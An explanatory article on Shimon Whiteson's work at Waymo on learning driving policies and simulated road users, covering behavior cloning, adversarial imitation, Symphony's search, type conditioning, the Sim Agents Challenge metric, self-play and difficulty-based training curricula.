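# Shimon Whiteson's research at Waymo: learned driving policies and simulated road users

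## Whiteson at Waymo and the problem of learning to drive from recordings

Shimon Whiteson is a professor of computer science at the University of Oxford. From late 2019 until 2026 he also worked at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, on teaching machines to drive from recordings of traffic. His research concerns policies, which are learned functions that map what a driver observes to the driver's next action. In imitation learning, a policy is trained to reproduce recorded expert behavior, without a reward function. In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward that people must specify beforehand. Most of the papers Whiteson and colleagues published at Waymo rely on imitation, and some of the later ones add reinforcement learning. All the papers are the work of teams, and one lists seventeen authors.

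Whiteson earned a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2007, spent eight years at the University of Amsterdam and moved to Oxford in 2015, according to the biography in Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 136* (2025). He has said he began as a skeptic about self-driving cars. In 2017 he and João Messias founded Latent Logic to commercialize their work on imitation learning, SiliconANGLE's *Waymo acquires AI-powered simulation startup Latent Logic* (2019) reported. Whiteson was the company's chief scientist. It built simulated motorists, cyclists and pedestrians for developers of autonomous cars to test against. Waymo announced on December 12, 2019, that it was buying the company. The team stayed in Oxford, which became Waymo's first European engineering hub. In 2026 Whiteson moved to Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, to lead a team on multi-agent learning.

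### Demonstrations from a traffic camera

This line of work began a year before the acquisition, with a roundabout in the Dutch city of Purmerend. Imitation learning needs demonstrations, which researchers had usually collected by staging them in laboratories or fitting special sensors. *Learning from Demonstration in the Wild* (Behbahani, Shiarlis et al., 2018) instead used 850 minutes of existing video from one ordinary traffic camera. Most of its authors, including Whiteson, worked at Latent Logic.

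To turn the video into demonstrations, the team first used an off-the-shelf detector to draw boxes around cars, buses, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. They had no access to the camera and could not calibrate it in the usual way, so they worked out its geometry by marking matching landmarks in the video and a satellite image. That let them place each box on the ground in three dimensions. A tracker then linked the boxes from frame to frame, producing about 10,000 car trajectories. On a sample with 43 hand-labeled trajectories, the system produced 97, mostly because it broke single journeys into pieces. The two rival trackers broke them into more pieces, producing 129 and 400 trajectories.

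The team rebuilt the roundabout in a game engine, where they could replay the recorded traffic from any moment and let a learned policy control some of the cars. The policy received simulated distance readings of its surroundings, its heading and its intended exit, and it output a small displacement for the next instant.

Those cars were simulated road users, which have a different purpose from a planner. A planner drives the autonomous car. It has a destination, knows only what has happened so far, and should drive well. A simulated road user gives the planner something to react to, and should drive as humans do, with the full range of human habits, including bad ones. The same training methods work for both, which is why Waymo, which was building a planner, was interested in a company that made simulated road users.

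### Behavior cloning and covariate shift

The simplest of these methods is behavior cloning, which treats driving as a prediction problem. Each recorded instant supplies a state *s* (the positions and speeds of everything nearby, the road layout, the traffic lights) and the action *a* that the expert took there. Training adjusts the policy π so that it gives the expert's actions as high a probability as possible:

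max E[log π(a | s)], with the average taken over the expert's recorded states and actions.

The policy doesn't have to drive to be trained with this formula. Training scores each recorded step separately, and the next state is always the one the human driver actually reached, regardless of what the policy would have done. Engineers call this open-loop training.

The problem arises when the policy drives the car. Suppose the recorded drivers nearly always stay within 20 centimeters of the middle of the lane, and the cloned policy steers slightly too far to the right. The error at each step is negligible, but after two seconds the car is 60 centimeters off center, and the recordings contain almost no examples of a driver steering back from there. The policy's output at that point is close to a guess, and it may well move the car further right, into states that the data cover even less. This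 drift into states that the training data did not cover is called covariate shift.

Suppose a policy errs on one step in a thousand while it remains in familiar states and, in the worst case, never recovers from an error. On average, it will spend about 5 steps off course in a 100-step episode and about 19 in a 200-step episode. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the time off course, because a longer drive offers more chances to err and leaves more steps after each error. For small error rates, the time off course grows roughly with the square of the episode's length. If the policy could recover from each error within a few steps, it would grow only in proportion to the length.

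The standard criticism of behavior cloning, that its error can grow quadratically with episode length, applies less broadly than it sounds. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) reanalyzed the method for training that uses the logarithm of the probability, as in the formula above. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and the family of policies includes the expert's own and uses one rule for all time steps. Then the worst-case gap between the copy and the expert grows only linearly with episode length, and if the total reward is held to a fixed range, it does not grow with length. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap did not widen as episodes got longer.

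Human drivers probably fall outside this result. Two people at the same yellow light may do different things, and without information about their intentions, a model can't distinguish them from one expert acting partly at random. Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general for random experts, but that growth is linear if, roughly speaking, mistakes are recoverable. They also expect that the instabilities practitioners report are real, and think existing theory is too coarse to explain them.

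One direct remedy for drift is to add noise to the controls while the expert is driving, which forces the expert to demonstrate corrections. Another, used by an algorithm called DAgger, is to let the learner drive and ask the expert what the right action would have been at every state it reaches. Igl, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Symphony*, a Waymo paper on simulated road users, that neither method is possible when working from existing logs. The drivers are no longer available to demonstrate corrections or answer questions, but Waymo does have a simulator.

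### Adversarial imitation

A simulator allows closed-loop training, in which the policy acts, the simulated car moves accordingly, and the policy continues from wherever the car ends up. Once the car has left its recorded path, there is no expert action to compare with the policy's, so the policy has to be scored another way. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, does this with a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to tell simulated behavior from recorded behavior.

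Training goes round a loop. First the current policy drives in the simulator for a while and produces a batch of states and actions. Next the discriminator D trains on that batch mixed with recorded driving, and learns to put out a number near 1 for recorded behavior and near 0 for simulated behavior. Then the policy changes so that its own driving earns higher values of D, and the loop starts again with fresh driving from the improved policy. Papers differ on which class gets the 1. With recorded driving at the high end, the contest is

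min over π, max over D: E[log D(s, a)] over expert data + E[log(1 − D(s, a))] over the policy's own driving.

For any state and action, a perfect discriminator's output, D, is the pair's frequency in the expert data divided by the sum of its frequencies in the expert data and under the policy. If being 60 centimeters off center makes up 1% of recorded driving and 9% of simulated driving, D there is 0.1, and training pushes the policy strongly away from that position. If the two frequencies agree everywhere, D is one half everywhere and the policy needs no further correction. GAIL penalizes drift directly because it compares states as well as actions, whereas behavior cloning only compares actions given the expert's states.

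Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, bound how far cloning and adversarial imitation can fall short of the expert. They assume endless episodes in which each step counts γ times as much as the one before, so the effective episode length is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps at γ = 0.99. For a training error ε, the cloned policy's shortfall is at most a constant times √ε/(1 − γ)², which is quadratic in the effective length, and a small constructed example shows that no better general bound exists. For adversarial imitation (GAIL), the shortfall is at most a constant times √ε/(1 − γ), which is linear in the effective length.

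The two ε's, however, measure different things. In cloning, ε is the error in predicting actions at recorded states, which ordinary supervised learning reduces reliably. In GAIL, it is the mismatch between the overall distributions of the policy's driving and the recorded driving, and reducing it requires training two networks against each other, which is unstable. Xu and colleagues say that their result does not make GAIL the better method overall.

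Behbahani and colleagues tested the methods on traffic recorded at the Purmerend roundabout. Each method controlled all the cars for stretches of 4,000 time steps, while pedestrians and other road users repeated their recorded movements. The team compared the resulting speeds and positions with the real ones, and counted collisions and missed exits. Plain GAIL and a variant built for many agents did relatively poorly. Behavior cloning compared well with both on these measures, which the team attributed to the abundance of data, but its cars soon drifted off plausible paths as small errors accumulated.

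Early in training, a GAIL policy drives so badly that the discriminator gives nearly everything a low score, which provides little information about how to improve. The team's remedy, Horizon GAIL, starts each simulated drive from a recorded state and lets the policy act for only one step at first, adding a step after every 100 rounds of training. A third network estimates the value of what would have followed, so that the policy still learns to account for later consequences. This version matched the recorded traffic most closely and collided least. The test recordings came from the same camera at the same roundabout as the training data, only at other times, so the results provide little evidence of how such a policy would perform at other junctions.

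### What a differentiable simulator adds

GAIL has another weakness in how it improves the policy. The discriminator's score depends on where the car ended up, which depends on the simulator, and standard GAIL treats the simulator as a black box. It can score a drive, but it can't calculate how the score would have changed if the car had steered a little less three seconds in. It has to estimate this from many sampled drives, and the estimates are noisy.

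*Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Baram, Anschel and Mannor, 2016) replaced the black box with a forward model, a differentiable function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. This makes the whole chain from steering command to discriminator score differentiable, so training can calculate how each early action affects each later score and pass that information back through time to the policy. The method is called model-based GAIL, or MGAIL. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) notes that MGAIL's gradient is exact but comes from an approximate environment, whereas GAIL uses an approximate gradient from the true environment. If the environment model is learned, its errors can bias the gradient enough to threaten convergence.

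Driving avoids much of that difficulty because a car's motion is simple enough to write down, as the Waymo teams did. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues, 2022) trains a planner whose action is the change in the car's state, so the next state is the current one plus the action. This rule doesn't have to be learned from data, and its derivative is trivial. It is also crude, because it doesn't limit how sharply a car can turn or brake. In a real vehicle, a separate controller carries out the motion as best it can.

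### Why neither teacher is enough

Closed-loop training deals with drift, but it doesn't supply what the recordings most lack, which is dangerous situations. When Bronstein and colleagues replayed the expert's own driving on 82,198 test recordings of ten seconds each, their simulator registered a collision in 0.05% of them, or about forty. (It approximates vehicles by boxes, so some of the forty may not have been real contacts.) That leaves very few examples of what to do in the second before a crash. The roundabout data had even fewer, because the team treated every trajectory with a collision as a tracking error and removed it before training. A discriminator doesn't fill the gap, because it scores resemblance to recorded driving and may give a car that passes a few centimeters from a cyclist much the same score as one that passes at a safer distance.

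A reward function can address danger directly, with a large penalty for every collision. But a policy penalized only for collisions does best by staying parked. If designers add a reward for progress, they have to decide how much risk to accept to save a minute, and the reward still doesn't specify how much room to leave a cyclist or when to edge forward at a crowded junction. Bronstein and colleagues cite the difficulty of designing a suitable reward as a reason to use imitation, and published driving rewards have had serious flaws. Reinforcement learning for cars also needs a simulator where the policy can make its mistakes, and what the policy learns there depends on whether the other road users behave like real ones.

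## Simulated road users that behave like real ones

The easiest way to fill a simulator with traffic is log playback, in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements. This works as long as the tested car does what the recorded car did. Suppose the recorded car drove down a street at 12 meters per second with another car 10 meters behind it, and a new planner drives down the same street at 8 meters per second. After three seconds, the tested car is 12 meters behind where the recorded car was, and the car behind has driven into it. A human driver would have braked, but the simulator records a crash even though the planner did nothing wrong.

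Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that playback drivers seem much more aggressive than real ones because they never give way. Hand-written rules tend to make drivers too accommodating. For example, the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead, produces drivers who accommodate almost anything. The alternative is a reactive agent, a simulated road user whose learned policy responds to what the other vehicles do.

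Reactive agents also have to differ from one another as much as people do. Suppose 70% of real drivers yield at a certain merge and 30% close the gap. If every simulated driver yields, each one behaves plausibly, but a planner that can't handle the other 30% will pass every test in the simulator. Estimates of how often a planner would crash depend on getting these proportions right.

### Symphony

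Symphony, which Igl and colleagues built at Waymo, runs several versions of a scene at once and keeps those that look most like real traffic. Each simulation starts from a run segment, a short recording of driving. In the main experiments, the learned policy controls the autonomous car and one other vehicle, such as the one it is merging with, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements.

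The policy samples its actions from a distribution, so copies of the same starting scene soon diverge. Symphony runs 4 of these copies, or branches, in training and 16 in testing. Five times a second, a discriminator scores each learned vehicle, with higher scores for driving that looks simulated. Every two seconds, Symphony adds up each vehicle's highest score from that interval to get a total for the branch. It then deletes the half of the branches with the highest totals and duplicates the other half. One bad moment by one vehicle can be enough to remove a branch. For example, a branch whose two vehicles had highest scores of 0.2 and 0.9 totals 1.1, so it ranks below a branch with 0.4 and 0.5, which totals 0.9.

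In one example, 16 branches simulate a car approaching a junction where a quarter of real drivers turn right. At first, 12 branches go straight and 4 start to turn, which matches the real proportions. Turning takes more precise steering, and the policy does it slightly worse, so at two seconds the lower half of the ranking contains 3 of the turning branches and 5 of the others. Removing those 8 leaves 7 going straight and 1 turning, and copying the remaining branches makes 14 and 2. If both turning branches rank in the lower half at four seconds, all 16 branches now go straight. The remaining drives all look realistic, but none of them turns right. This is mode collapse, the loss of variety that occurs when a model produces only the easiest kinds of behavior. It can happen quickly because a branch's copies can double in each round, so after four rounds all 16 branches can descend from a single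 original.

Symphony counters this by choosing the route first. Given the starting scene, a separate network samples a route, which is a sequence of lane segments, from up to 200 that the road map allows. It learns to sample each route as often as recorded drivers took it. All the branches share the route, and the discriminator receives it too, so the search selects only for how well the car follows that route. In the example, about a quarter of simulations would have 16 branches that all turn right, and the search would keep the best of those turns.

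The team measured the loss of variety with a "curvature divergence". Wherever a lane splits, they recorded how sharply the chosen branch bends, then compared the distributions of these curvatures in simulated and recorded driving. A divergence of zero means the distributions match. The table gives the results for behavior cloning on Waymo's proprietary data and on the public Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in ten-second simulations.

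| Method | Proprietary data: run segments with a collision (%) | Proprietary data: curvature divergence (×10⁻³) | Open data: run segments with a collision (%) | Open data: curvature divergence (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log playback | 0.99 | – | 3.04 | – |
| Behavior cloning | 16.65 | 2.82 | 24.65 | 1.32 |
| With routes | 17.25 | 1.38 | 23.27 | 3.50 |
| With search | 1.84 | 5.28 | 4.94 | 5.84 |
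| With search and routes | 1.80 | 1.24 | 4.86 | 2.82 |

The playback collision rates are above zero partly because of perception errors and the use of boxes to represent vehicles. On the proprietary data, search removed nearly nine tenths of the collisions but almost doubled the divergence, mainly by losing right turns. Adding routes brought the divergence down to less than half its original value. The open data give weaker support. Routes again reduced the divergence that search had added, but plain behavior cloning still had the lowest divergence, although the estimates are noisy. When the team doubled the simulations to 20 seconds on the proprietary data, adding routes to search raised collisions from 6.05% to 7.76%, so more variety can mean more collisions. Before these additions, MGAIL, the adversarial method that passes gradients through the simulator, had a collision rate of 5.34%,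 far below that of cloning. After them, its rate was 2.40%, slightly above that of cloning.

These low collision rates come from the policy and the search together, and the search uses hindsight. If a car pulls out in front of a playback truck, the program can delete that branch once the result is known, so in the remaining branches the driver seems to have known where the truck would go. Igl and colleagues accept this leakage of future information because the recorded future is always available when the simulator runs, and they want realistic traffic rather than a forecast. They also note that such hints can mislead once the learned vehicles have departed from the recording. Deleting bad outcomes is also risky when testing a planner. Montali and colleagues warn that a cruder method, which discards simulated futures containing collisions, may discard crashes the autonomous car caused and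 so make the car look safer than it is.

### Goals inferred with hindsight

A route specifies where a driver is going but not whether the driver is hasty, timid or distracted. A more flexible approach uses a network called an encoder to compress each recorded trajectory into a code for the driver's "type". The policy then learns to reproduce the trajectory from the code. During simulation there is no future trajectory to compress, so the simulator draws a type at random, following the frequencies found in training.

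*Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Igl, Shah and colleagues, 2023, with Whiteson as last author) uses a traffic light to show how this can go wrong. If the light is red half the time and drivers always obey it, the encoder, which sees the whole drive, can assign type 0 to everyone who stopped and type 1 to everyone who went. The policy can then reproduce every recording perfectly by following the type and ignoring the light. In the simulator, the type is chosen at random with equal odds, so the car drives through half of all red lights.

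The type should encode only what the driver decides. If one driver in twenty ignores the light, a good code records whether this driver is paying attention, and the policy must use the light's color to choose an action. But ordinary training doesn't favor this code over one that means "stop" or "go", since both reproduce the recordings. Even a harmless-looking code can leak chance events. For example, a goal position only a few meters ahead reveals that the driver is about to wait. The team calls the resulting mismatch conditional type shift. The policy encounters unfamiliar combinations of state and type, such as a red light with a type that means "go", whereas in covariate shift the states themselves are unfamiliar.

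Their remedy, Robust Type Conditioning, includes those combinations in training. In part of each batch, the types come from the encoder, and the policy must both match the recorded trajectory and produce driving that a discriminator classifies as real. In the rest, the types are drawn at random, as they will be in the simulator. Random types have no corresponding recorded trajectory, so the training signal comes only from the discriminator. The policy has no way to distinguish the two kinds of type. If it relies on a "go" type at a red light, the discriminator penalizes the resulting unrealistic driving, so the policy learns to use the light itself, rather than the type, to determine whether the light is red.

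The team tested this on the open dataset and averaged the results over 20 training runs. A policy trained only on inferred types collided in 35.08% of run segments, compared with 6.39% for Symphony's routes without its search, 5.39% for MGAIL without types, and about 4.2% for Robust Type Conditioning. The rate in the recordings was 1.16%. The shift doesn't affect Symphony's routes, because a list of lanes can't encode when a light will change, but routes also can't express driving style. The team used the distribution of distances traveled as a measure of style. This distribution was further from the recorded one with routes (a divergence of 6.44 × 10⁻³) than with Robust Type Conditioning (2.17 × 10⁻³ or 2.56 × 10⁻³, depending on the version), though the figure for routes varied widely between runs.

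The policy with a 35% collision rate tied for best on one common measure, which counts only the simulated drive closest to the recorded path out of 16 attempts. A policy can therefore score well with one good attempt even if the other 15 are bad.

### Scoring many futures against one

Researchers had little agreement on how to measure realism. A simulator can achieve a low collision rate by keeping every car parked, and measuring distance from the recorded path penalizes reasonable alternatives. Waymo opened the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge in March 2023 to provide a common test, and Whiteson co-wrote the paper describing it. Entrants receive a map and about one second of recorded traffic. They must produce 32 simulations of the next eight seconds, each covering every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene (up to 128). Their models must take in the updated scene ten times a second.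 The autonomous car and the rest of the traffic need separate models, so that Waymo could in principle replace the car's model with a new planner.

For each starting scene there is only one recorded outcome, so nobody can compare the simulated distribution with the real one directly. The score instead measures how probable the simulations make the recorded outcome. In 2023 it used nine measures: four of speed and acceleration, three of interaction (collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision), and two of position on the road. For each road user and measure, the program sorts the values from the 32 simulations into a histogram. Then it looks up p, the share of simulated values that fall in the same bin as the recorded value at each moment, and computes

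score = exp(average over time of log p).

The overall realism score is a weighted average of the nine scores. It rewards variety, because p is close to zero for a bin that no simulation reached. One of Waymo's baselines scored 0.338 when it repeated its most likely prediction 32 times and 0.421 when it drew varied predictions.

The histogram pools all eight seconds, so a simulated driver can brake a second later than the real one without lowering its score. Pooling also means a perfect copy can't score 1. If a car spent half the recording at 5 meters per second and half at 10, 32 exact copies put half their values in each bin, and the speed score is 0.5. In 2023, exact copies of the recordings scored 0.722 overall. Vehicles that kept their last speed and heading scored 0.287, and the best entry, MVTE, scored 0.645. MVTE and its simpler version, MVTA, were the only entries trained in closed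 loop.

The top scores have since bunched together. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists SMART-R1 at 0.7855, TrajTok at 0.7852 and exact copies of the recordings at 0.8330 under the 2025 version of the metric, which added red-light violations. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports 0.7865 for a simulator trained only by imitation. Waymo held no formal contest in 2026 but kept the leaderboard open, according to its *Challenges* page.

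Score differences in the third decimal place may not mean much. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse made 32 copies of collision-free recordings and inserted artificial crashes. One crash in each of the 32 copies cut the score from 0.82 to 0.57, but crashes at every moment of a single copy barely changed it, because the metric only registers whether a copy contains a crash. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, Cornelisse also found apparent collisions in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories and apparent road departures in 16.3%. Nearly all the collisions must be labeling errors. A driver who copied the recordings exactly but without these apparent mistakes would score only 0.72 and come 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

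The challenge also doesn't test how simulated road users respond to an unfamiliar planner, which is part of the purpose of reactive agents. Entrants control the autonomous car themselves, a limitation that Montali and colleagues acknowledge. No new road users enter the scene after the start, which rules out a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. The score covers only selected road users, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds a second test that counts collisions and violations among all moving road users.

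### Realism against reliability

Some researchers doubt that resemblance to human driving is the right target. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, observe that simulated road users in the top two entries of 2024 collided in 5–6% of scenarios and left the road in 6–12%, while the recorded drivers almost never did either. If one simulation in ten contains an accident that is an artifact of the simulator, engineers have to examine every failure to see whether the planner was at fault.

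Their alternative is self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of one policy drive all the vehicles and learn by interacting with each other. Each vehicle's goal is the end point of a recorded trajectory. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.75 each for colliding and leaving the road. Nothing in the reward favors driving like a human. The team trained the policy for a day on a single graphics processor, then tested it on 10,000 unseen scenes. On average, 99.81% of the vehicles in a scene reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road.

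The team reports at least a fifteenfold improvement over the leading imitation models, but the comparison favors its own policy. By the team's description, the rivals' 5–6% is a share of scenarios, while its own 0.44% is a share of vehicles, many of which only had to stay where they were. At least one vehicle failed in about 9% of scenes. The policy also knew where each vehicle would end up, and the test had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Still, engineers can adjust the policy's crash rate through the reward, which is useful for testing and which imitation doesn't allow.

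Cornelisse and colleagues say it is unclear how closely their agents resemble people. Later measurements suggest that pure self-play makes agents somewhat less realistic, at least by the challenge's standard. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports a score of 0.68 for pure self-play and 0.725 with an added training term that keeps the policy close to human data. A version of SMART, an imitation model that predicts each vehicle's next half second of movement much as a language model predicts the next word, scored 0.755, although it collided more often. Some of that gap may be due to how the score treats error-free driving.

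Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, apply reinforcement learning to realism itself. They start from SMART and use the challenge's score as the reward. The difficulty is that the score is a single number for a whole group of simulations, so it doesn't show which of them helped. Their solution is to recompute the score with each simulation left out in turn:

reward for simulation i = average of all the leave-one-out scores − score without i.

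Suppose four simulations have leave-one-out scores of 0.77, 0.78, 0.78 and 0.79, which average 0.78. The group scores below that average without the first simulation, so the first gets +0.01. The group scores above it without the fourth, so the fourth gets −0.01. The other two get 0. A further penalty keeps the policy close to the original imitation model.

This raised the score from 0.7824 to 0.7867, with the traffic-light term set to its maximum for every model to allow comparison with older entries. On the same scale, the 2023 winner scores 0.7469. The gain from the reward is small, and imitation can match it. *AutoWorld* lists RLFTSim at 0.7857 on the 2025 metric, just below its own result. When Ahmadi and colleagues instead rewarded the policy for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, realism on the validation data fell slightly, from 0.7804 to 0.7786. They caution that the score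 is only a proxy, and that it may be leveling off because the metric is flawed rather than because simulators are nearly perfect. Training directly on the score also rewards a policy for reproducing the mislabeled collisions that Cornelisse found in the recordings.

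## A planner trained by imitation, and the choice of what it learns from

Unlike a simulated road user, a planner has to reach a destination, and it can't use Symphony's search, which relies on hindsight. Bronstein and colleagues used a search on the road map to choose the route and a policy, trained by imitation, to control how the car moves along it.

### From a route to a movement

The policy receives as an input a goal route, a sequence of points found by searching a graph of the city's lanes. The nodes are fixed points along the lanes, and the edges are maneuvers between them, such as staying in lane, turning, merging or changing lanes. Each edge's weight is roughly the time that vehicles have taken over it in the past, so the search finds the quickest path. The human drivers who supplied the demonstrations were trying to follow routes from the same search. In the training data, the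 route therefore usually matches what the driver intended, so the policy can learn what a goal route means.

The other inputs are the car's own recent movement, the movements of nearby road users, points sampled from the road map, and the traffic lights. A standard transformer, the type of network behind language models, compares every item with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of items. The team instead used a learned array of fixed size that takes in each group of inputs in turn and accumulates a summary, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of items. A recurrent unit carries information from one time step to the next.

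From this summary the policy computes a probability distribution over the car's next displacement *a*, built from eight bell curves:

π(a | s) = φ₁N(a; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + φ₈N(a; μ₈, Σ₈).

Each curve N is centered on one displacement μ and has its own spread Σ, and the weights φ add up to 1. The simulator draws a displacement from the mixture, moves the car by that amount, and runs the policy again for the next step. The recordings have 15 steps per second, so at 9 meters per second each displacement is about 60 centimeters.

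The policy uses a mixture of bell curves because good drivers do different things in the same situation. If half pull out around a double-parked van and half wait behind it, a policy with a single bell curve does best in training by aiming for the average, which leaves the car halfway into the next lane. With several curves, the policy can put one on each choice.

Training combines MGAIL, the adversarial method with a differentiable simulator, and behavior cloning in one loss:

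L = λ_D L_D + λ_P L_P + λ_BC L_BC, where

L_D = E[log D(s)] over the policy's driving + E[log(1 − D(s))] over expert data,

L_P = −E[log D(s)] over the policy's driving,

L_BC = −E[log π(a | s)] over expert data.

The first term trains only the discriminator, and the second trains only the policy. A simulated state that scores 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one that scores 0.5, where the discriminator can't distinguish simulated states from real ones, adds 0.69. The third term is ordinary cloning. In the main experiments, each adversarial term had twice the weight of the cloning term.

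### Almost as good as the expert, on the expert's route

To train the planner, the team cut driving data from Waymo vehicles that had covered over 100,000 miles in San Francisco into 10 million ten-second run segments. They kept a tenth of the data for testing and never split one vehicle's driving from a single day between the training and test data.

They tested in closed loop, which is harder than planning from positions that a human driver reached. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of test in *LaWanle*, using planners that drive from camera images. When four leading models planned turns from the human driver's positions, 86–95% of the plans succeeded. When the same models drove through turns themselves, they passed only 9–68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even under a more lenient rule. Small heading errors inside the junction were often enough to cause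 a failure. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entry, toward whichever side the model handled worse, made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed.

The table gives Bronstein and colleagues' results on 82,198 test segments. The planner received the route the expert followed, while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. A segment counts as a success if the car keeps to the route, stays on the road and hits nothing.

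| Driver | Success (%) | Left the route (%) | Collision (%) | Left the road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, replayed | 98.62 | 1.07 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Behavior cloning | 94.18 | 0.69 | 4.60 | 0.75 |
| MGAIL | 97.45 | 0.74 | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| MGAIL and cloning | 98.22 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.37 |

Closed-loop training removed most of the collisions that cloning produced, and adding the cloning term to MGAIL removed about a third of the rest. The combined planner's success rate is within half a percentage point of the expert's, but this measure counts a missed turn and a crash equally. The planner missed its route less often than the expert, which partly offsets its collision rate in this measure. That rate was about fifteen times the expert's, with collisions in roughly 630 segments against 40.

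The comparison is unfair to the planner in one respect, because replayed traffic can run into the planner's car when it departs from the recording. The team did not determine fault, so these figures don't show how many of the 630 collisions the planner caused.

### Routes the expert did not take

In other respects, the recorded route makes a policy look better than it is. If the expert turned right, the car may already be slowing down in the right-hand lane when the recording begins, and the drivers around it then leave room for the turn. A policy can use these cues to reach the correct street without having learned to follow instructions.

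Bronstein and colleagues tested for this on 18,593 segments where the route search had found more than one route. A version of the planner that received no route still took the expert's route in 73% of these segments, but took a different designated route in only 21%. The team attributes the difference to hints in the other vehicles' movements. Some of it could also arise because the expert's route was the quickest one and may often have been the obvious choice.

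Later work suggests that such hints matter. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed surrounding vehicles at random from simulated scenes. The policies they tested drove worse, even though fewer vehicles should have made driving easier. This indicates that the policies relied partly on vehicles that had no bearing on what they should do.

With the route as an input, the combined planner succeeded in 97.05% of the 18,593 segments on the expert's route and 89.65% on a new one. Collisions rose from 0.67% to 4.41%, and route failures from 1.90% to 5.67%. Behavior cloning's success rate fell further, from 92.22% to 80.34%. Bronstein and colleagues concluded that giving a policy the route as an input may not be enough to make it follow the route reliably. They suggested adding constraints or reinforcement learning, and Whiteson and colleagues later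 tried reinforcement learning with BC-SAC.

A new route also makes log playback less realistic, because the car departs further from the recording. To see how much this mattered, the team replaced the eight road users nearest the recorded path with reactive agents controlled by a policy from the Symphony work. They could only use segments in which the car's sensors had seen all eight throughout, which left 4,406, most of them crowded.

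On new routes in these scenes, replacing replayed traffic with reactive agents cut the planner's collision rate from 14.09% to 7.27% and raised its success rate from 78.05% to 85.69%. So replay caused about half of the collisions. The planner also missed its route less often, probably because some routes had been impossible to follow unless another driver gave way. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also calls replayed traffic insufficient.

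Even with reactive traffic, about 7% of busy ten-second segments ended in a collision. The simulated road users may have caused some of these collisions, and the planner had never trained alongside them. Still, the rate is far higher than the 0.77% in the main test, even though the planner's average performance looked nearly human.

### Scoring recordings by difficulty

Most recorded driving is uneventful, so an average over random segments mainly measures how well a planner handles easy situations. To find difficult segments, Bronstein and colleagues trained a classifier that scores each segment's difficulty from 0 to 1. They simulated a planner on recorded scenes and asked people to mark realistic collisions and close calls, which occurred in 5,600 of the 145,000 simulated trajectories. The classifier learned from these labels to estimate how likely a planner is to have a collision or close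 call in a given scene.

When the team sorted the test segments by this score, every planner and the expert did worse on the harder ones, where cloning fell furthest behind. Combining MGAIL with a cloning term gave better results than MGAIL alone on segments of average or high difficulty, but MGAIL alone did at least as well on the easiest.

*Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022), another Waymo paper that Whiteson co-wrote, applies the idea of scoring tests by difficulty to the choice of training data. The planner trains on recordings of real driving. The synthetic experience in the title consists of simulated runs by other planners, whose collisions and near-misses supply the labels for the model that scores each recording's difficulty. "Off-policy" means that this experience comes from policies other than the one being trained.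 "Zero-shot" means that the scores apply to a new planner without adjustment, so nobody has to simulate that planner first to find out which recordings are hard for it. This saves compute, since one model can score the whole archive for any number of planners.

The team sorted the recordings by score into ten buckets and changed the mix as training went on. Each bucket initially supplied 10% of the examples. The shares then shifted geometrically (by ratios rather than fixed amounts) until, at step 200,000, the hardest bucket supplied about 35% and the easiest about 1%. The planner therefore learned ordinary driving first and kept seeing some of it throughout training.

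Compared with ordinary training, which treats all recordings alike, the schedule reduced collisions from 1.46% of segments to 1.25% and failures of all kinds from 3.33% to 2.92%. Both gains are modest, and the evidence for fewer collisions is more important than the drop in total failures, part of which is doubtful. The 14% improvement in route adherence reported in the abstract is a fall in route failures from 1.38% of segments to 1.19%, and the body of the paper describes these two rates as comparable. Yet that difference could account for nearly half of the reduction in total failures.

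Training only on the hardest recordings backfired because the planner got worse at easy driving. This is covariate shift caused by the choice of data. A policy trained almost entirely on crowded junctions and tight merges has few examples of open roads to learn from. Most driving is easy, so even slightly worse performance in easy scenes can outweigh the gains in hard ones.

### Difficulty and usefulness

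The schedule is based on the assumption that a recording on which other planners crashed is a good one for this planner to learn from. That may be wrong, because the scene could be so unusual that the lesson never applies again, or this planner could already handle it well.

*PAD* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of each demonstration for a particular planner. It first runs the planner on a separate set of scenes and records how far the planner scores above or below its average in each one. It then uses the gradients of the training loss to predict how much each candidate demonstration would improve the planner's imitation of the expert in each of those scenes. A demonstration's value is the sum of these predicted improvements, each weighted by the planner's score in that scene minus its average. For example, if a demonstration is predicted to improve imitation by 2 in a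 scene where the planner scored one unit above average, and by 1 in a scene where it scored one unit below, its value is 2 − 1 = 1.

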